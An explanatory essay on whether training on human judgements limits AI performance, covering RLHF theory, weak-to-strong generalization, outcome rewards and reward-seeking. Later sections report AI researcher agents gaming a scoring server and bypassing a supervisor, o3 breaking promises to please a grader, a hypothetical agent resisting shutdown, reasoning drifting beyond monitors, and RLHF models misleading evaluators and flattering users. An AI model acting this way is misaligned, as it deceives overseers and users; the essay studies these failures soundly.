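If preferences reflect regret, a developer who fits the usual summed-reward formula to them gets an estimate of each action's advantage and treats it as a reward. The agent then adds up these advantages over its horizon. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, proved that the same behavior remains optimal if the estimates are exact. Measured against perfect play, the best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest total an agent can collect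 from any state is therefore 0, which it gets by choosing the best action each time, at any discount factor. Knox and colleagues think this may be why the summed-reward formula works so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

Estimated advantages can all be off by the same amount. The formula compares clips of equal length, so adding half a point to every step doesn't change its predictions, and the preferences can't rule out such a shift. An agent that adds up the shifted scores gains half a point for every extra step it takes, which brings back the positive circuit. Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on how much the agent can score by going round a loop. They recommend taking the action with the highest estimated advantage, which is equivalent to setting γ = 0.

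They apply the same reasoning to chatbots, which developers usually train as if the conversation ended after a single reply. If people's comparisons of replies measured only immediate reward, this training would ignore the rest of the conversation. If the comparisons measure advantage, it is correct, because the rater has already taken later messages into account. A chatbot trained this way can be at most as far-sighted as its raters.

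This affects whether a longer horizon can raise the ceiling. In the A/B task, holding earns 3, and sacrificing earns −1 now and up to 10 in B, which the evaluator values at only 2. Three ways of giving feedback lead to different results when the agent adds up his scores at γ = 1:

- He reports the rewards themselves. The agent compares 3 with 9 and sacrifices.
- He scores each action by how far it falls short of the best one he knows. Holding gets 0 and sacrificing gets −2. In B, retreating gets 0 and pressing on gets less than 0. The agent can do no better than 0, so it holds, exactly as it would at γ = 0.
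- He scores sacrificing at −2 but is pleasantly surprised when pressing on pays 10, and scores it at +8, the excess over the 2 he expected. Sacrificing and pressing on now adds up to 6, and holding to 0. The lead of 6 points is the same as in the true returns, so the agent sacrifices.

So a longer horizon compensates for the evaluator's blind spot only if some of his feedback responds to what actually happened. In the third case, his forecast for B was wrong, but his later surprise corrected it. Training at γ = 0 would never link that surprise to the sacrifice.

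A forecast can also make learning much easier, as Christiano and colleagues found with the Atari racing game Enduro. The player scores by overtaking other cars, which an agent that starts with random moves hardly ever manages, so a standard algorithm trained on the game's score made little progress. Human raters tended to prefer clips in which the car made any progress towards overtaking. The agent therefore got credit well before the game awarded points, and it ended up outperforming the algorithm trained on the score. But the raters knew how to overtake, so they were passing on a strategy they understood. On another Atari game, Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level, and the researchers suggested that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

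### What evaluators believe about the agent and its world

To predict what an action will lead to, a rater must assume something about what the agent will do next. The regret model assumes that raters imagine the agent will act perfectly from then on. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) argues that raters instead imagine what they expect this particular agent to do. Its example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff edge or a long road inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may teach a clumsy driver to take it and go off the cliff.

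One experiment tested this with clips of a simulated self-driving car. Some participants first watched the car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously, both legally. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that participants said they were extremely confident about.

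In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an agent made random moves near a cliff and how often the rater believed it did. A steady agent earned 7.9 points on average when the rater knew it was steady, and 3.5 or less when the rater thought it was clumsy. An agent that moved at random half the time also did best when the rater judged its randomness correctly. Accurate beliefs did not always help, though. An agent that moved at random 10 per cent of the time did better when the rater assumed it never did. The researchers suggest showing raters the agent's current behaviour at intervals during training so that their expectations stay accurate.

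Forecasts also depend on how the rater thinks the world works. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, IJCAI 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students. The participants helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid with holes. The researchers told half that the ground was stable and the other half that it was slippery near the edges. The participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so experience couldn't correct what they had been told.

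Participants gave feedback in three ways: choosing between two routes, dragging a route into a new shape, and placing obstacles to make the elf replan. In all three, those who believed the ground was slippery favoured longer routes away from the holes, although everyone had the same goal. The instructions changed people's estimates of the risk, which predicted their feedback. This indirect effect was about 0.46 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.65). The instructions also had an effect that the risk estimates didn't explain, and some people may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted.

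Most reward-learning methods assume that the rater knows how the environment works. If he avoids a safe shortcut because he wrongly thinks it is slippery, such a method can infer that he prefers longer routes, and the agent will keep taking them. Watching the agent might correct his belief, but Shaheen and colleagues point out that a cautious rater may never let the agent try the shortcut.

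## Can a model do better than the people who trained it?

The limit depends on what evaluators can recognise as good. An agent can stay within it and still perform a task better than its evaluators, or judge better than any one of them. It would exceed the limit only if training on people's judgements reliably taught it strategies that none of those people would have recognised as good. Researchers have reported several ways in which models outperform the people who trained them, but none of these clearly exceeds the limit.

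### Recognising a backflip

Christiano and colleagues taught their simulated robot to do backflips without demonstrating a backflip or programming a reward for one. They themselves chose between the clips instead of hiring contractors. They used 800 choices to teach another simulated robot to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an agent in the racing game Enduro to stay level with other cars.

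The backflipping robot exceeded human performance, but stayed within what its evaluators could recognise, because its reward came from a model that predicted which clips they preferred. As with the manoeuvres in the Atari games, however, they didn't have to recognise the movements that prepare for a flip, because the training horizon of 200 steps (5 to 20 seconds, depending on the robot) was much longer than their 1.5-second clips.

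An agent can also fail to learn a behaviour that its evaluator can recognise. *Preference Transformer* (2023) describes using 300 human choices to teach the same kind of robot to do two backflips in one jump. A person can count the rotations in a clip, but a reward model that scores each moment separately can't, and an agent trained with such a model failed to learn the double backflip. An agent did learn it when the reward model took earlier moments into account.

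### Outvoting individual mistakes

A model that only imitates chess players can play better than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three models on games from the website Lichess, using players rated up to 1000 for the first, 1300 for the second and 1500 for the third. Each model learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given a board, the rules or any reward. In matches against the chess program Stockfish, the first two reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone they had imitated, but the third did not surpass the players it was trained on.

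The first two models played this well only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how a model chooses among possible continuations. At temperature 1, a model picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. Zhang and colleagues proved that its average result at this setting equals the average of the players' results if all the players are equally likely to face any given position, so it can't beat the best of them. Near temperature 0, where the models did best, a model nearly always picks the most probable move, which amounts to holding a vote among the players.

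Suppose three players each find the right move in 70 per cent of positions, and each position offers a choice of two moves. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them are right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784,

so the vote beats every voter. If they all go wrong in the same positions, the vote is right 70 per cent of the time, exactly like each of them.

Real players probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose all three misjudge the same 20 per cent of positions, and each judges the rest correctly 87.5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, and the vote is right about 77 per cent of the time. Adding more voters of this kind would bring the figure closer to 80 per cent but never above it, because the vote would still be wrong on the positions they all misjudge.

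Voting can even make a good move less likely. If each player has a 30 per cent chance of seeing the point of a rook sacrifice, three players voting by majority will choose it about 22 per cent of the time, and a large crowd will almost never choose it.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because its players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes extra random blunders, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. In positions common enough to measure, mostly openings, the variety of moves did fall as the rating limit rose. This comparison covers only three data sets, but another result also suggests that the models gained by avoiding blunders. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. Zhang and colleagues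 add that their results aren't evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't.

The most common answer can be right even when most people are wrong, as long as their wrong answers differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts who each had the right answer to only 20 per cent of questions about a fictional world. A model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent correctly, because the experts made different errors and the right answer was usually still the most common one. Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share misconceptions, so choosing the most common answer won't always help.

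They describe two other ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. It can learn each subject from the people who know it, provided that people write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts from different people. If one expert knows who founded a company and another knows where that founder was born, the model may be able to say where the company's founder was born. Neither expert could do this alone, but together they could confirm the answer.

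Averaging works for evaluators as well as for players. A reward model fitted to many raters' choices can judge better than a typical rater, because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But raters who all learned chess from the same books may underrate the same sacrifices, and averaging would not remove that shared error.

### Extrapolating from poor play

Many methods infer a reward from demonstrations by finding one that makes the demonstrator's behaviour nearly optimal, so an agent trained on that reward ends up about as good as the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which starts from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward model that gives higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward, using the same formula as the Atari experiments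 with human comparisons, and then trains an agent by reinforcement learning on the predicted reward. If the better demonstrations of running cover more ground, the predicted reward may keep rising beyond the distance any demonstrator reached.

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on eight Atari games, using 12 demonstrations per game from partly trained programs, ranked by their true scores. The agent beat the best demonstration in seven games. In Breakout it scored 221 to the best demonstration's 32, and in Q\*bert about 32,000 to 800. A program that imitated the same demonstrations did worse than their average in every game.

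The researchers also had people rank the demonstrations. Six people compared each pair, and the researchers used the most common answer. These answers matched the true scores on only 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, but T-REX still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

T-REX can thus outperform both the demonstrations and the best play that anyone ranked. Evaluators may still be able to recognise the improvement, since a person who can rank two poor games of Breakout could presumably also see that a much better game is better.

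Q\*bert is a harder case. The agent found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which none of the demonstrations contained. An evaluator scoring each jump might well not have seen why the jumps were useful. But the agent learned the trick by reinforcement learning over many steps, which is not myopic training. Its success was also partly luck, because the reward model for Q\*bert predicted the true scores of better games poorly.

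Extrapolation worked badly in other games. In Pong, the reward model gave higher rewards to long, close games. Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, before the agent could play well. Their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. In the adventure game Hero, T-REX scored zero, although the best demonstration had scored over 13,000.

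Extrapolation assumes that whatever separates bad play from mediocre play also separates mediocre play from excellent play. In beginners' chess games, the better player is often the one who loses fewer pieces. A reward model fitted to rankings of such games might just reward keeping pieces, and would then penalize a sacrifice that leads to checkmate.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

A capable model might also learn what its evaluator is trying to judge and then judge it better than the evaluator does. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI tested this by using a small language model as the evaluator. They trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to a task and then had it label new examples. It made some mistakes. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large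 model on correct answers.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (large model's score with correct answers − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent right, the student 70, and the large model trained on correct answers 80, the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as the model trained on correct answers.

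| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | Effect of the most successful remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 when the gap in size was largest |
| Chess puzzles (find the best move) | near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models were close in size | training a series of models, each supervising the next larger one, gave a clear improvement |
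| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | first training the student on the text of the replies, without the preferences, added 0.1 to 0.2 |

Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to what the large model already knows. The labels only have to indicate which task is wanted, not teach the model how to do it. A strong chess player who sees a beginner's list of "best moves" may realise that she is supposed to find the best moves, and find better ones than the beginner did.

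But she would match the list even more closely by copying the beginner's mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect that a student with unlimited labels would copy its supervisor perfectly, for a PGR of 0. The same argument sets the ceiling for an agent trained on approval. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the labels. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Still, larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did.

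The third task, the reward-modelling step of RLHF, had the weakest results. A student that recovers a tenth of the gap judges replies only slightly better than its supervisor. If people supervised a superhuman model in the same way, its reward model would presumably judge only slightly better than they do. Burns and colleagues concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to such models. They did not run the reinforcement learning stage, in which a chatbot could also have exploited the reward model's errors.

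They also name two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. A superhuman model trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, so it may copy them more easily than their students copied a small model's mistakes. Their students had probably also been trained on human answers to similar questions before the experiment, but no such text would exist for a strategy that nobody has thought of. One small experiment with image classifiers suggests that this second advantage isn't essential, because the student clearly beat its supervisor even though it had not previously been trained on labels.

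In each of these experiments, the student outperformed one particular supervisor. On the chatbot task, it could not have outperformed human judgement even with a PGR of 1, because people's preferences counted as the correct answers.

### Later work on weak supervision

Theoretical papers from 2025 mostly confirm that a student must avoid fitting its supervisor's labels too closely. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analysed a simple image-recognition network and found that, when data is plentiful, the student corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose this gain if training continues. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against excessive training, and finds that the supervisor must itself generalise well and estimate accurately how often it is right. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*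 (2025) proves that, in its model, training on biased labels does not converge on the truth however much data there is.

Few of these studies involve strategy, since in most the model gives a single answer. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, extended the approach to tasks with many steps. They trained a strong model on a weak model's attempts, including the failed ones, and reported better results. But telling failed attempts from successful ones usually requires knowing how they turned out, which is information beyond the weak model's opinion of each step.

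A student model can't correct a supervisor's mistake that it would make itself. *CritICL* (2026) found that small and large models from the same family tend to share their most common kinds of error, and that the similarity between families is much weaker. The paper uses this finding to help large models by studying small ones' failures, but the finding also suggests that a student from its supervisor's own family may make many of the same mistakes.

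A model may also learn the wrong idea of what the evaluator wants. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested related methods that train a model only on easy questions, or without any human labels. In one test, a model had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. Most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. In another test, the prompt asked whether politicians' statements were true, but nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead. No method was reliable across all the tests. They did not test weak-to-strong training itself, though they note that it uses similar techniques. They warn that such failures could go unnoticed, because people would use these methods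 where they can't check the answers.

The highest PGR on chatbot preferences came from AI systems doing the research. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that two people spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, not far above the 2023 results. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the AI systems' best method also achieved 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, but their second-best method made performance on code worse.

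These methods have yet to work on a large commercial model. Wen and colleagues tried one of them on Claude Sonnet 4. It had scored 0.78 in the original experiment, but here it gained half a percentage point, which was within the noise. They suspect they had not drawn out the model's own assessment of the replies well enough for it to correct the labels.

The AI researchers also had help that would be unavailable on problems humans can't judge. They could submit as many ideas as they liked to a server that held the correct answers and returned a PGR for each. Some exploited this by trying random variations and keeping whichever scored best. On the coding task, one bypassed the weak supervisor by running the programs it was supposed to judge and reading off the results. Anthropic disqualified such entries, but even the legitimate methods came from hundreds of hours of trial and error guided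 by measured scores.

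## What changes when outcomes replace human judgement as the reward?

An outcome reward depends on what happened, such as a game won, a test passed or a proof checked. It can teach an agent a strategy that no evaluator understands, like the sacrifice in the A/B task, because the strategy only has to work. But the agent first has to come across the strategy, and someone has to choose what to measure.

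### The argument for grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for training on outcomes. They object to "human prejudgement", in which an expert scores an action, or picks the best of several, without seeing the consequences. They write that this usually leads to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent can't discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates. They propose grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the agent's environment. For example, a language tutor's reward could come from its pupils' exam results, and a materials designer's from the measured strength of the material.

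Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. Its evaluators would presumably have scored that explanation highly. People got past such ideas by making predictions and checking them against the world, and Silver and Sutton think agents must do the same.

They write in one passage that prejudgement "usually" leads to the ceiling, but in another that agents trained in this way cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The Atari experiments, which used a long training horizon, showed that the second claim is too strong. Part of the ceiling comes from the one-step horizon, not from having a person supply the reward.

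People would still set the goals. In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user asks an assistant to improve her fitness, and a neural network turns the request into a reward computed from her heart rate, sleep and step count. If she is unhappy with the results, her feedback changes how the network combines these measurements. She never has to judge whether a training plan is sound. People can also supply a grounded reward themselves, for instance by reporting whether a cake tasted good, instead of having an expert judge the recipe beforehand.

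A commenter on *Physics of RL*, a blog post about how training shapes motives, describes how the fitness reward could go wrong. A powerful agent might force the user to exercise forever on pain of death, and stop her from switching it off or changing its goals. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward bit by bit, as signs of human concern appear. This works only if the agent allows the correction, which the commenter doubts. Silver and Sutton concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act alone for long periods. In *Entry #3*, a critical blog review, Sans accuses them of dismissing profound challenges.

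Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that reinforcement learning had its early successes in closed problems with precisely defined rewards. Games are the clearest example, so they show what outcome rewards can do under favourable conditions.

### Imitation and winning in Go and StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaGo provides a direct comparison between copying people and learning from results. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict the next move in 30 million positions from human games. It predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time. They then let a copy of this network play against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the game ended. The copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. Without searching ahead, it also won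 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time. The best earlier network trained only on human moves had won 11 per cent of its games against Pachi.

The full AlphaGo program combined its networks with a search through possible continuations, and it played better when the weaker, imitating network supplied the moves to search than when the outcome-trained network did. The researchers guessed that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, while training on wins narrows the choice to one. Games played by the outcome-trained network were still the better source for estimating who was winning.

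AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. It learned to predict which moves its own search would select and who would win. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) compared it with a network of the same design trained on human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. An evaluator who scored moves by their resemblance to professional play would therefore have preferred the weaker player. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

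The video game StarCraft II is harder to learn from results alone, because a game involves thousands of actions and random play almost never wins. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, therefore first trained an agent to imitate human players. It reached a rating of 3,699, above 84 per cent of human players. After further training on wins and losses, with no discounting, the final agents were rated between 5,835 and 6,275, depending on which of the game's three races they played, and ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. During this second stage, the agents also earned extra reward for following strategies taken from human games. Without this guidance, they might never have found many strategies worth refining.

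All three projects compared training on outcomes with training by imitation. None trained a program on a professional's score for each move, which would have directly tested the limit set by human understanding. One famous move gives some idea of what a professional's score might have been.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo played five games against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in the world. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, next to one of Lee's. Players normally avoided such a move so early because it lets the opponent build secure territory along the side.

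Cade Metz reported the reactions to the move in *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (*Wired*, 2016). "That's a very strange move," said one of the English-language commentators, who held the highest professional rank. The other said, "I thought it was a mistake." Lee took nearly 15 minutes to reply. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten five months earlier, also found the move odd at first but soon thought it beautiful. AlphaGo's network estimated about a one in ten thousand chance that a human would play it. AlphaGo won the game, and the match by four games to one.

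If the commentators had been training AlphaGo by scoring each move as it appeared, they would probably not have reinforced this one. But Fan Hui's change of mind suggests that an expert with a little more time could have recognised the move's merit, so the limit would have depended on how long the evaluators thought before scoring. A single win also doesn't prove that the move was the best one available.

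Outcome training left AlphaGo with blind spots of its own. In the fourth game, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also given odds of about one in ten thousand, and AlphaGo responded badly and lost.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has something close to the rules of a game. In a language such as Lean, a mathematician or an AI writes a proof as code, and a program checks every step. An agent can then earn reward for a proof that no person has read. Silver and Sutton recount that DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

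Formal checking now reaches research mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers written by an unreleased model. About 45 per cent came with Lean code, according to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. It had warned that results without formal proofs might contain mistakes (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The release shows how widely a checker can replace a human judge of proofs, whether or not OpenAI used such checks to train the model.

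A computer-checked proof can be too long for anyone to follow. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and the mathematician Anthropic asked to examine it needed a machine with 96 processor cores to run the check.

People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip would do no harm, because a false statement has no valid proof. A slip that made a statement easier to prove would be more dangerous, because the checker would accept the proof and an agent in training would be rewarded for it.

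For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. Similarly, in December 2026 OpenAI claimed in six papers to have disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns whether a certain kind of space must be an ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) cites a build report that says the checker accepted a proof of one counterexample. One would be enough to refute the conjecture, but OpenAI also claims that infinitely many exist.

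Reading a statement is usually much easier than following its proof, so a proof checker saves people most of the work. But the statement can also be long. The company Axiom has a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. So people who judge the goal instead of the strategy can still be limited by what they understand.

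### When outcomes come late or leave something out

Learning from results takes many attempts. Suppose a new opening move raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to 52 per cent. Over n games, luck typically shifts the observed win rate by about 0.5/√n. It takes 2,500 games to reduce that to 1 percentage point, half the size of the improvement. AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million games in its first three days, so it could play 2,500 in minutes. A company or government that tries one strategy a year could not learn this way.

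Silver and Sutton mention that a new drug needs trials in the real world, however well an AI designs it. They count this as a possible safety benefit, since it may naturally slow AI progress. The need for real-world trials also means their proposal helps least where consequences take years to appear. A simulator could supply results faster, but then the agent learns whatever works in the simulator, including strategies that work only because of the simulator's errors.

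Outcomes that arrive quickly can still leave out much of what people care about. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes training environments by how often they reward each action in each situation. If an automated scorer checks only whether the agent completed its task, it rewards completion in every situation, even where a person watching might have wanted the agent to stop, for instance because finishing meant deleting a colleague's files. In controlled experiments, agents have also learned multi-step ways to exploit gaps between what is scored and what people want.

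Outcome rewards may also make an agent's reasoning harder to read. Many language models write out a chain of thought before answering, and developers read it to monitor the model. Rewarding the right answer doesn't directly constrain the reasoning that leads to it. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) proves that reinforcement learning on checkable outcomes allows the chain of thought to drift without limit from normal language, whereas training on written examples does not. In his experiments, the drift appeared when a model learned to solve problems that the original model could not be prompted to solve. He also proves that developers can't limit the drift without limiting the expected reward. If he is right, reasoning becomes hardest to follow when outcome rewards teach a model something new.

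### Models that learn to please the grader

A model can get high scores by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the right things, nobody can tell which the model is doing by watching it. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found a way to distinguish the two (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*).

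The researchers took two copies of the same model and trained them further on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that prefers finishing the task. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A model that cared only about what its leadership wanted would break the promise more often when it believed the leadership preferred finishing. A reward-seeking model would break it more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing.

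They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

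The late version had broken the promise at close to this 87 per cent rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that rewards completion did not make it less honest. The belief that honesty would earn reward did change its behaviour.

Another sign came when the researchers taught the models that graders and other authorities preferred different styles of code, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities. In a separate test on gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

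In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after outcome training, and did not find the effect. Outcome training can therefore go together with reward-seeking, as in the late o3 result, but it doesn't always. Reward-seeking doesn't require an outcome reward either. Højmark and colleagues count a model trained on human preferences as having a grader too, and an agent trained on approval has an incentive to predict its evaluator's score.

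Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, training on more varied tasks favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts, divided equally among tasks. A trick that works on only one task gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are 10 tasks, but only 10 if there are 1,000. The habit of asking what the grader will check might help on all 10,000 attempts in either case.

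*Physics of RL* had earlier simulated a toy version of this. A model that started out less inclined to think about reward could still end up doing so if training included enough different environments. This result depends mainly on assuming that thinking about reward gives the model an advantage on average, and that the habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The post acknowledges that some of the toy model's other assumptions are unrealistic and calls for experiments to test it. By the same reasoning, varied training should also favour honest general skills. One commenter gives the example of arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader.

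Current training is varied. Lambert (2026) writes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that a large developer may now use about a million environments. He adds that reinforcement learning on balance takes more computing than pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text.

### Which tasks still need a human judge

Outcome rewards have spread furthest where a test is inexpensive, quick and hard to game. Some AI research tasks now have such tests. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattery, which public benchmarks already measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues chose these problems because benchmarks could show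 whether a fix worked. They contrast these problems with others, such as finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers, where people judging the work could miss an AI researcher's errors.

Similarly, in mathematics, a checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but it doesn't assess whether the definitions are useful or the theorem was worth proving. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help in translating mathematics into code, but warn that translating everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage.

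Much of what people ask of a chatbot can't be tested against outcomes, or can't be tested in time. Someone who asks whether to leave a job may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never find out how the other choice would have gone. A developer could reward the model when the user comes back happy a week later, but the user may be happy because the model flattered them. Training an agent to give such advice still depends on someone judging the advice before most of its consequences are known.

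## Does it help to show evaluators the consequences of a chat assistant's reply?

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

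In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI soon admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case doesn't show how much harm the ratings did by themselves.

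Tests before the release missed the problem, partly because they relied on the same kind of feedback as the training. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and trusted the users' reaction.

### More approval without more accuracy

Immediate ratings can also reward a model for seeming right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this by having people check answers that a model gave before and after RLHF. Thirty-five evaluators were given questions about long passages, each with two possible answers. After reading the model's choice and its argument for it, they had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a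 program worked, and they could run it. The researchers knew the correct answers.

| Task, and reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, model of general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading questions, model of people's judgements on this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
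| Programming, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. With two answers to choose from, an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the outputs of the trained models, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

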